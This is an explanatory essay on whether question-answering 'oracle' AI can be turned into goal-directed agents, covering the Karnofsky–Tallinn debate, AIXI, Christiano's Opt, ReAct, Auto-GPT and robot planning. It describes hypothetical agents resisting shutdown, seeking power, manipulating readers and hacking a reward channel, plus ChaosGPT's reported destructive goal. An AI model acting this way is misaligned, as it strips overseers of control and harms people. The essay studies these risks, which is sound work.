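# Oracle AI as a component of goal-directed agents, and whether other general techniques avoid the problem

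## What oracles and agents are, and how the argument runs

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, place orders or move machinery, and the person who asked decides what to do with the answer. Since at least 2005, people who worry about very capable AI have hoped that an oracle could provide most of the benefits, such as a cancer drug or good advice on a hard decision, without the dangers they associate with systems that pursue goals in the world. People who make the objection examined here accept that a safe oracle may be possible. They argue that an oracle is most useful as part of a system that acts, so somebody will build such a system and the dangers will return.

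### Oracles, tools and agents

Narrow oracles are already common. According to Katja Grace's reading notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gives the pocket calculator as an example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but it can only give answers.

Oracles differ in the questions they take. A predictor returns probabilities for statements or outcomes, given stated conditions. A weather service that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% is a predictor for one narrow subject. An optimiser takes a scoring function, which is a rule that gives every candidate a number, and returns the candidate with the highest score. For example, a spreadsheet solver can take a formula for profit and return the price that gives the highest profit. A general question-answerer, such as a chatbot with no access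 to anything beyond the conversation, takes questions on any subject in ordinary language. These kinds can overlap, since anyone can use a general question-answerer as a predictor or an optimiser by asking "how likely is it that..." or "which plan would...".

pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, pass on an older taxonomy that makes a different cut. It separates oracles that are themselves agents, with answering as their goal, from oracles that have no goals at all. Among the goalless ones it lists an "advisor", which works out what people ought to do, and it concedes that a question-answerer can be hard to tell apart from an advisor. That concession matters, because advice about what to do is exactly what someone needs who wants to turn an oracle into something else.

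A related idea is tool AI, which computes and displays options and leaves a person to choose and act. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool AI is defined by how the machine and its user divide the work, whereas an oracle is defined by its output, so most tool AIs are also oracles.

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, and carries them out. Yudkowsky, in *Advanced nonagent* (2016), breaks this into five steps. The agent observes reality, builds a model from its observations, uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions, chooses an action based on how much it values the forecast effects, and carries it out. Then it observes the results and starts again. A self-driving taxi does something like this many times a second. It observes the road, forecasts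 what would happen if it braked or changed lanes, chooses an action, and carries it out. A system is goal-directed if it performs the fourth step, choosing its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about.

### Where the hope came from

The wiki's editors credit Bostrom with the name "oracle". In an early statement of the idea, a December 2005 email titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that it looked easier to specify the goal of answering a question within tight limits than the goal of remaking the world in line with humanity's considered wishes. In his example, the system had five seconds, a fixed set of circuits and a fixed set of sources to produce the most accurate answer it could find, as a ten-page printout. The owners could then ask for drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI. Bostrom added that "preferred option" might be too strong a phrase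 for this approach. He was replying to Michael Wilson, another member of the mailing list, who had objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise the world, with the asker as intermediary.

Karnofsky instead asked why anyone would build a goal-directed system at all. In 2011 he was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making goal-directed AI safe. He first made his case in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), and then in an essay of May 2012, the relevant part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program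 has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

Karnofsky then generalised the example into a contrast between two programs with the same first step:

1. Both programs calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data.
2. The tool displays that action, along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. The agent executes it.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to have software display the result of a calculation instead of acting on it, wherever the two steps can be separated. Since nearly all existing software can run this way, he considered a tool the natural default for very capable AI too. He distinguished tools from the oracles he had read about, which he understood to be confined agents with their own aims. Under the definition used here, his tool is an oracle without goals.

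The 2011 exchange contains a version in pseudocode. A loop runs through every possible action, passes each to a prediction function, scores the predicted outcome against what the user asked for, and keeps the highest-scoring action. The last line reports that action. If it carried out the action instead, the program would be an agent. Karnofsky saw nothing in the reporting version that would act on the world by itself, though Tallinn had doubts about the prediction function. Karnofsky thought the program would be safe if its user had good intentions and dangerous if its user was greedy or malicious.

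*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, gave oracles an academic treatment in the same year as Karnofsky's essay. It discussed ways of physically confining an oracle, the difficulty of programming a system only to answer questions, and the human weaknesses an oracle could exploit through conversation. As pedrochaves and colleagues summarise it, the paper cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act. Chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* then compared oracles and tools with what Bostrom calls genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own towards long-range objectives. Grace records the chapter's judgements that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it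 looks. The possibility of emulation weakens the original hope, since an oracle that can stand in for a sovereign is only as safe as the way people use it.

### Why people fear goal-directed agents

The main fear is what an agent would do to reach its goal. An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps with almost any final goal, such as resources or staying in operation. Suppose a very capable agent runs a company's warehouses as cheaply as possible and compares plans by their expected cost. If the managers switch it off next month, costs go back up, so plans that prevent the switch-off score better, even if nobody programmed the agent to want to survive. Plans that bring in more computing power or leave fewer people able to change its instructions also score better. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals in *Superintelligence* includes self-preservation, keeping one's present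 goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

A modest final goal does not obviously make an oracle safe. pedrochaves and colleagues describe an oracle whose only goal is to have correct beliefs. It works out that it could answer a hard question more accurately by converting all the matter outside its box into computing hardware.

How much of this would happen is open to dispute. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will in fact seek it. An agent that plans only an hour ahead, or that has very few actions open to it, may have no worthwhile way of gaining power, however useful power would be. Karnofsky objected in the 2012 essay that the paper people usually sent him on this subject, by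 Steve Omohundro (2008), defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts on the world to achieve them, so it cannot show that capable AI must have goals. He was right about this, but the argument against oracles holds even if capable AI has no goals of its own accord, as long as somebody supplies one.

### The six premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. A general oracle can answer questions about actions and their consequences.
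2. A short program that asks such questions and carries out the best answer is a goal-directed agent.
3. That agent is worth more to its users than the answers alone.
4. So some of them will build it.
5. It has the dangers of goal-directed agents although its component has no goals.
6. No equally general technique avoids this.

Tallinn had made most of these points in emails by the end of May 2011. He called a safe oracle inherently unstable, because connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to it would produce a powerful optimiser. His example was a program that keeps asking the oracle which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a main loop was easy, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human. Tallinn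 also argued that people would add the loop because groups with rival systems would be under pressure to cut the time each system spends waiting for the next human instruction.

Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but thought it would have little effect on the outcome. He expected the first unscrupulous owner of such an oracle to ask it how to build superweapons, follow the instructions, and win. He thought such an owner would be very unwilling to let the system act by itself. By 2012 he was also arguing that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from doing it. This is a reasonable policy position, but as a reply to premise 4 it concedes a lot, because it assumes that people will build agents unless somebody prevents them.

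The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because an oracle that couldn't answer questions about the effects of people's actions would be of little use in medicine or engineering and would hardly count as general. Premise 2 depends on the oracle being fast and accurate enough for the loop to make progress. Premise 3 probably holds for some tasks and fails for others. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought tools very effective for finding a route between towns, but agents "much more useful" for complex plans that involve research and experiments. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that acting also makes a system more intelligent. But Grace points out that if an AI system needs a human check only once a day and does an enormous amount of work in between, the check is only a very small disadvantage. Premise 4 is easy to satisfy,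 since "some of them" could be a handful of users, though how bad that would be depends on how capable their oracle is and what everyone else has.

Premise 6 is that no other general technique avoids the problem. Unlike the other premises, it is a claim that something does not exist, so one good counterexample would refute it. Without it, the other five premises show only that oracles don't avoid the problem, and another technique still might. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a predictor without goals, is one attempt to find such a technique.

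### Where the goal can lie

Premise 5 implies that a system can be goal-directed even if its intelligent part has no goals. This sounds odd until we specify which thing is supposed to have the goal, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the component, the oracle itself. Yudkowsky points out that an agent is still an agent if developers give it only a text channel and treat whatever it writes as a suggestion. It now acts through text, and its readers are part of the environment it is trying to influence. He uses two formulas to distinguish it from a genuine planning oracle. The agent picks the output π with the highest E[U | do(π)], the utility (U) it expects if it issues π. The planning oracle picks the π with the highest E[U | do(π), humans obey plan], the utility expected if it issues π and people then follow it. Under the agent's formula, persuasive wording raises the score,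 because an ignored plan achieves nothing. The planning oracle's formula assumes obedience, so persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, makes a similar point with a simpler example. A tool that searches for the plan that would yield the most paperclips will return an appalling-sounding plan if that plan scores highest, and its owner will refuse it. A tool that searches for the sentence that would yield the most paperclips when spoken to its owner is much more worrying.

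In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a powerful oracle needs at least the goal of answering questions, with subgoals such as choosing good ways to solve problems. If so, the danger exists before anyone writes a loop. Premise 5 is meant to hold even if he was wrong.

A system can also have a goal that its oracle lacks. In Tallinn's oxygen example, the oracle may answer every query truthfully and choose no answer for its effects, yet the whole system observes, chooses and acts so as to remove the oxygen. The goal is in a line or two of the surrounding program, so even a thorough examination of the oracle alone would not find it. Correctly certifying that the oracle has no goals would therefore not establish whether the system was safe to run.

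A person and an oracle can also act as an agent together. *Decomposing agency* divides agency into goals, planning capacity, awareness of the situation and the capacity to carry plans out, and notes that human institutions already split these up. Management consultants, for example, supply planning to clients who have their own goals. Someone who asks an oracle how to seize power and follows its advice splits agency in the same way. This case worried Karnofsky most in 2011, more than a program with a strange goal. Leaving the last step to a person therefore does not remove goal-directed behaviour, because the person becomes part of the system that pursues the goal, though a part that can hesitate or refuse. People are also slow and limited in number, so Grace expects that there may be strong pressure to automate their share of the decisions too.

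## How an agent is built around an oracle

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what someone could build, so a good way to test them is to go through the construction step by step and see what it needs. The simplest version puts a scaffold around a predictor. A scaffold is ordinary code that queries a model, stores the results and carries out actions.

### The loop around a predictor

The scaffold repeats these steps:

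1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely each outcome is, given the record so far.
3. Multiply each probability by a number for how good that outcome is, and add up the results.
4. Carry out the action with the highest total.
5. Record what happens and start again.

A single formula covers steps 2 to 4:

```
a* = argmax_a  Σ_o  P(o | h, do(a)) · U(o, a)
```

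Here a is a candidate action, o is a possible outcome, and h is the history of everything the program has observed and done so far. P(o | h, do(a)) is the predictor's estimate of the probability of o, given h and that the program carries out a. The utility function U(o, a) returns a number for how good it is to get o by doing a, taking the action's drawbacks into account. Σ_o means "add up over all outcomes", and argmax_a gives the action with the highest total, which is a*.

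Suppose the goal is to deliver a parcel by noon. The program can send a van, a courier or a drone, and the predictor gives their chances of arriving on time as 0.70, 0.85 and 0.60. The courier is the most likely to be on time, but the options cost 5, 25 and 10, so the program's choice also depends on how much an on-time delivery is worth.

| Option | Chance by noon | Cost | Score if delivery is worth 100 | Score if delivery is worth 200 | Score if lateness is worth 100 |
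|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.70 | 5 | **65** | 135 | 25 |
| Courier | 0.85 | 25 | 60 | **145** | −10 |
| Drone | 0.60 | 10 | 50 | 110 | **30** |

If delivery is worth 100, the van is the best choice, because the courier's extra 15 percentage points are worth only 15 and cost 20. The courier becomes the best choice once delivery is worth more than about 133. A saboteur who wants the parcel late would send the drone. The predictor gives the same three answers in every case, so the goal is only in the line of code that defines U, which can be replaced.

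Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), separates beliefs from goals in the same way. His agent has a world model, a utility function and a rule for choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. His example is a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Levine adds that beliefs matter too, since a pizza drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the destination will leave the pizza in traffic.

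Up to step 4, the program is a calculation that a dispatcher could do on paper. Step 5 lets it recover when things go wrong. Say the van is in a traffic jam at eleven o'clock. The program adds this to h and queries the oracle again. Leaving the parcel in the van now has a 0.20 chance of success at no further cost, which scores 20. Sending a courier to meet the van has a 0.65 chance at a cost of 25, which scores 40. The program therefore sends the courier, without needing a rule about traffic jams.

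Even such a simple program pursues a goal, because it changes its commands when their effects change. Suppose a software fault swaps the van and drone commands. After a few examples, a good predictor would swap its forecasts for the two commands, including the costs, and the loop would issue the drone command to get the van. A thermostat also responds to what it measures, but Levine points out that if you wire it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room it used to warm, because it has no model of what its output does.

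So premise 2 holds for the parcel program. A parcel dispatcher with three options is harmless, so the more important question is whether the same few lines of code would still work with a far better predictor and far more actions to choose from.

### AIXI, the limiting case

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, designed an agent around a predictor that is about as good as a predictor could be. It is based on a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their forecasts of what comes next. Solomonoff's method makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter put a version of it into the standard equations for choosing a sequence of actions when the probabilities are known, and called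 the resulting agent AIXI.

AIXI's definition fits on one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), also by Hutter. It is easier to read with the predictor split off as w:

```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + ... + r_m) · w

w = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs
    o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m when given the actions a_1 ... a_m
```

The agent is at step k and runs until step m. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. The lower formula is Solomonoff's predictor. ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program that is inconsistent with the history.

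The upper formula searches over action sequences. For each possible action now, it averages over everything the agent might then observe, takes the best action after that, averages again, and so on until step m. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average. The sum of rewards serves the same purpose as U in the parcel example. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, so the goal remains a replaceable part even in this limiting case.

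*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that AIXI may never converge on the best actions if the weighting of programs is badly chosen.

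Nobody can run AIXI, because its predictor is uncomputable. Hutter also designed a version that competes only with agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most time t per step, but its own computing time grows as t · 2^l. That is far too slow for any program of interest, since even 125 characters of text take up about a thousand bits. Cruder approximations do run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world it predicts, which would matter for a real agent because someone could unplug its computer.

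I would not lean on AIXI as evidence that anyone can build such an agent soon.

It does support premise 2, since it shows that a good enough predictor needs only a search and a reward to become a very general agent. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind and include Hutter, draw a practical recipe from it, in which developers would train an increasingly universal predictor and then add scaffolding for planning and decision-making. They leave open how closely today's scaffolds follow this recipe.

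### The cost of looking ahead

The search in AIXI would take an enormous amount of computation even if prediction took none. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 100^10, or 10^20, futures. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years.

A program can avoid this by using the predictor differently. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that never simulates the world. For each available action, it uses the predictor to get the probability of each possible total reward over a long stretch of future steps. It multiplies each total by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest sum, apart from an occasional random action to explore. Then it observes the result, adds it to its history and repeats. This procedure matches the parcel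 loop almost line for line. With ten available actions, it needs forecasts for only ten actions at each step, however far ahead the forecasts reach.

Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, this agent eventually comes as close as you like to the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes that the true pattern of rewards is among the hypotheses the predictor considers. It doesn't establish how long the agent would take or what it would do in the meantime.

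This saving makes the goal harder to replace. Kim and Lee's predictor forecasts the total of one particular reward, so a new goal means learning new forecasts, whereas the parcel predictor forecasts outcomes and a new goal needs only a new U. How easily someone can replace an agent's goal therefore depends on what its predictor forecasts.

### Building the agent from an optimiser

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts instead from an optimiser, an imagined magic box called Opt. Its input is a program U that takes a string of n bits and returns a number. Opt returns the string that gives the highest number, using only n times the compute of running U once. Trying every string would take 2^n runs, so for 100 bits Opt needs the equivalent of 100 runs, while brute force needs about 10^30. Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt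 can also search for programs.

Christiano uses the box to build a simple agent:

1. Collect data from many sensors. One of them is a "reward channel", which carries a number for how well things are going.
2. Call Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well. The scoring function could be the probability that a candidate program gives to what the sensors really recorded.
3. Call Opt again to find a policy π that gets a high reward when it interacts with M. The scoring function could run each candidate against M and add up the predicted reward.

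Someone then connects π to real sensors and controls. The first call produced a predictor and the second produced something that acts well according to that predictor, so a sufficiently good optimiser builds most of the agent by itself.

Christiano calls this design unaligned because only the reward channel connects it to what people want. Suppose the channel counts parcels scanned as delivered before noon. Opt returns whichever policy gets the highest count in M, and that policy might scan parcels that never left the depot. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote in a comment that the system would most obviously try to seize control of the reward channel. If the channel is hard to tamper with and the policy plans far ahead, Christiano expects the policy may acquire influence in the world to get a high reward.

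He calls it a benchmark because a safe design has to compete with it. Ideally, the extra resources needed for safety would shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total, and at worst they would stay a constant factor. This is a demanding standard, because the unsafe agent needs only two calls to Opt. Iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal for training a system in stages with each version helping to supervise the next, would need many. If nobody can do better, the safe version will need far more resources for the same abilities, and premise 4 becomes easier to believe.

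Opt is only a thought experiment. Wei Dai pointed out that the worst case actually takes 2^n runs, and Christiano agreed. Opt could also help with safety, since its owner could search for inputs on which π behaves badly and refuse to run π if any were found. But that requires a program that can recognise bad behaviour, and another commenter doubted that anyone could write one.

### What each kind of oracle still needs

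The parts that a builder has to add depend on the oracle.

| Part | Predictor | Optimiser | General question-answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A utility function | A scoring function, which every query needs anyway | A sentence in the question |
| Candidate actions | A list from somewhere else | Only a definition of what counts as a candidate | None, since it can suggest them |
| Memory | A record to include in each query | Stored sensor data, plus whatever the policy keeps | A transcript to send with each question |
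| Loop | A few lines of code | A few lines of code | A few lines of code |
| Means of acting | Accounts, machines or people | Accounts, machines or people | Accounts, machines or people |

The loop is the easiest part to build. Supplying a goal is also easy if any goal will do. It is much harder to specify a goal that leaves out nothing important. The parcel program's utility function, for example, gives no weight to a van speeding past a school. Premise 2 requires only that the agent have some goal, even one that omits important things, which is part of why the argument worries people.

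A predictor can only rank the candidate actions it receives, which is a serious limitation when there are too many to list. Three vehicles are easy to list, but a 50-word plan drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^200 possible versions, so the builder needs something that proposes a few sensible ones. A text predictor can do this indirectly if the scaffold prompts it to predict what an experienced dispatcher would write next.

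Memory is simple to add but can be expensive. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) formally models ordinary code that sends queries to an oracle. The code can store transcripts and summaries, but it must send whatever the oracle needs with each call, and users pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the code resends everything, the hundredth query contains 100,000 tokens and the whole run comes to about 5 million. Wang shows that a system with the same underlying abilities can be cheaper if it keeps its own state between calls. This gives developers a financial reason to move the memory and the loop inside the oracle, which would then no longer be an oracle in the sense used here.

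The difficulty of acting varies most from task to task. A program that fixes software needs little more than a password and permission to run commands, whereas one that moves parcels needs vehicles, or a budget and a booking site. Acting also makes mistakes more serious. Wang notes that a wrong answer from an ordinary oracle can usually be remedied with another query, but a wrong action can make the goal unreachable, however many queries follow.

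### Where the questions fall short

All of this depends on the oracle being able to answer the scaffold's questions. In *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes on the site Cognitive Medium, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen suggests that an oracle that perfectly solved a standard problem such as image classification might help us do surprisingly little else. A perfect image classifier might not be able to pick out the separate objects in a picture, and a program that can do this for still pictures may lose track of the objects in a video.

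Nielsen's best example is a system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Perhaps it understands the mathematics in some sense, but its users can't ask it questions or get it to prove theorems, because it only takes in a text and returns a translation. As Nielsen puts it, "interface matters". He concludes that there is no narrow problem whose solution would give us general AI, though he allows that further training might make some neighbouring problems easier.

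This limits what people can build from narrow oracles. A perfect predictor of delivery times can be used to build a good dispatcher, but nothing else. The limit weakens premise 1 much less, because that premise is about general oracles. A system that takes any question in ordinary language already has the interface that the translator lacks.

A general oracle can still answer a slightly different question from the one the loop needs. The formula requires a prediction of what will happen if the program carries out a, but a predictor trained on records of past behaviour may instead predict what usually happened when people did a. Suppose drivers in the records took the ring road only when their radio reported that it was clear. The predictor learns that vans on the ring road arrive on time. When a program with no radio considers the ring road, the predictor treats that choice as a sign of clear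 traffic and overestimates the probability of arriving on time. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions, because the model treats its own actions as evidence for observations that nobody made.

They also describe a mismatch they call predictor-policy incoherence. The value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and the prediction may be based on the wrong later behaviour. If past dispatchers gave up whenever a van got stuck, the predictor will rate the van poorly, even though this program would send a courier to meet it. Repeatedly retraining the predictor on the agent's own actions reduces both problems, so they are mostly obstacles to building an agent quickly from an off-the-shelf predictor, and a builder with more time can work on them.

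### The classifier of chess moves

Another objection is that there is no sharp line between oracles and agents. For example, a classifier trained to grade chess moves by quality looks like a plain oracle, because it only returns a grade for each move. But if someone relabels the highest-graded move as "the move I play", the same model becomes a chess player.

Researchers have built a chess agent that works almost exactly this way. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes models trained to predict the value of every legal move in a position. The training data contained about 15 billion move values, which the chess engine Stockfish calculated for positions from 10 million games. The largest models play at grandmaster level against humans, with a rating of 2895 in fast online games, although they do no explicit search during play. The scaffold only has to list the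 legal moves, get the model's value for each and play the move with the highest value.

The result also bears on how much computation looking ahead requires, because Stockfish did the searching in advance and the model learned to approximate what Stockfish found. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls the approximation remarkably good but says that a perfect copy was not yet achievable. The goal is also partly in the training data, as it is for Kim and Lee's predictor. A programmer can make the program play to lose by changing "highest" to "lowest", but no such edit would make it protect its queen for as long as possible.

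The chess example strongly supports premise 2, since it shows how little a builder may have to add. It is weaker support for the claim that oracles and agents are the same thing, because Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and executing it still applies, and the owner can decide whether to connect the classifier to the board. But the owner can't rely on the classifier to stay an oracle, because someone else could connect it without changing anything inside it. Developers have already connected language models, which began as text predictors, to systems that execute their outputs.

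## Predictors that have been turned into agents

A language model begins as a predictor of text, called a base model. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it can estimate well how likely each token is to come next in any passage. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and queries the model again. A base model is close to the general predictor of premise 1, because its training text covers almost every subject and includes many accounts of what people did and what happened afterwards. Developers have been putting language models into loops since 2022, and others have done the same with models that predict video.

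### ReAct and Auto-GPT

*ReAct* (2022) described an influential early loop for language models. The prompt contains a task, the available commands and one or two worked examples. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. Reason. The model writes a "thought", for example that it needs the opening dates of two museums to work out which is older.
2. Act. The model writes a command, such as a search for the first museum, and the scaffold runs it.
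3. Observe. The scaffold adds the search result to the text, and the model continues from there.

The cycle ends when the model writes the command to give a final answer. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A thought therefore counts as an action, though it changes only the transcript and, through it, what the model writes next.

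In this loop, the goal is a sentence in the prompt. The model predicts how the transcript of somebody doing the task would continue, and the scaffold treats the prediction as an instruction, whereas the parcel program scores a list of options. Most of the experiments used PaLM, a Google base model, so they were a fair test of what a predictor could do in a loop. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the system succeeded 34 percentage points more often than one trained to imitate expert play.

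It is less clear that the model was choosing actions for their effects. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and found that success in games like ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even swapping words in the examples for synonyms could hurt performance. These early agents may have been copying a pattern more than planning, which would make them rather weak evidence for premise 2.

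Predictors that have been turned into agents are better evidence for premise 4. On March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, published a free program called Auto-GPT. The user gave it a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. The program then had GPT-4 split the objective into smaller tasks and work through them, searching the web and saving files without waiting for further instructions. GPT-4 was no longer a pure predictor, since OpenAI had also trained it to give answers that people preferred, but that training mostly concerned single replies rather than long tasks.

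Auto-GPT became hugely popular but didn't work very well. It often repeated the same subtask endlessly because it had no record of having finished it. It also made things up, then relied on them in later steps. Each step cost about 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens. Even so, Richards's company raised $12 million that October. Within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, someone set up a version called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about people on Twitter.

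### A video predictor that moves a robot arm

A robotics example is clearer because the predictor, the goal and the search remain separate. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the model had to predict a numerical summary of the missing parts instead of their pixels, so it didn't have to guess details such as the position of every blade of grass.

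A model trained this way can forecast how a scene will continue, but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left, because it has no input for the action, written do(a) in the parcel example. The researchers therefore froze the first model and trained a second, smaller one on top of it, using under 62 hours of footage of a robot arm and a record of the gripper's position in each frame. The second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned to predict the next frame's summary from the frames so far and the movement the arm was about to make. The footage included both successful and failed attempts, and the researchers did not label which were which. Neither model received a reward for completing a task.

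To use the predictor, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program then looks for the movements that solve

```
a* = argmin_a  ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁
```

Here z is the summary of the current camera image, s is the position of the gripper, and P(a; s, z) is the predicted summary after the movements a. The double bars denote the distance between that prediction and z_goal, the summary of the photograph. A smaller distance means a better plan, so the negative of the distance serves as the utility function. The program tries 800 random candidate plans, keeps the best ones, generates 800 more that resemble them, and goes through ten such rounds. It carries out the first movement of the best plan, takes a new image and starts again. Choosing each movement takes about 16 seconds.

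Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training footage, and ran each task ten times per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. The table gives averages over both laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC with search | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
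| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so these are rough, and it's odd that the arm did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. The comparison with Octo is also imperfect because the two models were trained on different data. Octo learned from over a million recorded robot runs, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC, but Octo wasn't trained on the million hours of web video that V-JEPA 2-AC had.

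The researchers also put Cosmos, a model that generates full video frames, into nearly the same loop. Choosing each movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates. In the one laboratory where they tested it, Cosmos reached the target position 80% of the time but never picked up and placed the cup or the box, which V-JEPA 2-AC did in 80% and 50% of trials, respectively. Because the loop was nearly the same, most of the difference must come from the predictor's speed and accuracy. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the approach behind V-JEPA 2 as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, instead of reconstructing everything.

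This matches premise 2 almost exactly. A model that only predicts, a measure of distance and a short search together form a system that pursues whatever goal the photograph shows. But people did the long-range planning for the pick-and-place tasks. They supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Prediction errors and the computation needed for the search both grow with longer sequences, so the system couldn't yet plan the whole task from the last photograph alone. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

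### What a base model can already do

Language agents improved enormously after Auto-GPT, and the source of that improvement matters for premise 2. If it came from better predictors, a good enough oracle needs only a short program around it to become an agent, but if it came from training models to act, turning an oracle into an agent this way may be much harder than the argument suggests.

The training in question is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to high reward. In a common version, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct solutions more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether this teaches a model anything new in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base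 Model?* (2025). They compared trained models with their own base models by a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions the base model could already find, and had sometimes narrowed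 the range of problems they could solve.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that gets much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any extra training. It favours complete answers to which the base model assigns a high probability, by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Calculating this for every possible answer is infeasible, so the program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and using the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's score from about 50% to about 75%, compared with about 79% after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, it scored slightly higher than the trained model. The method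 needs more computation for every answer.

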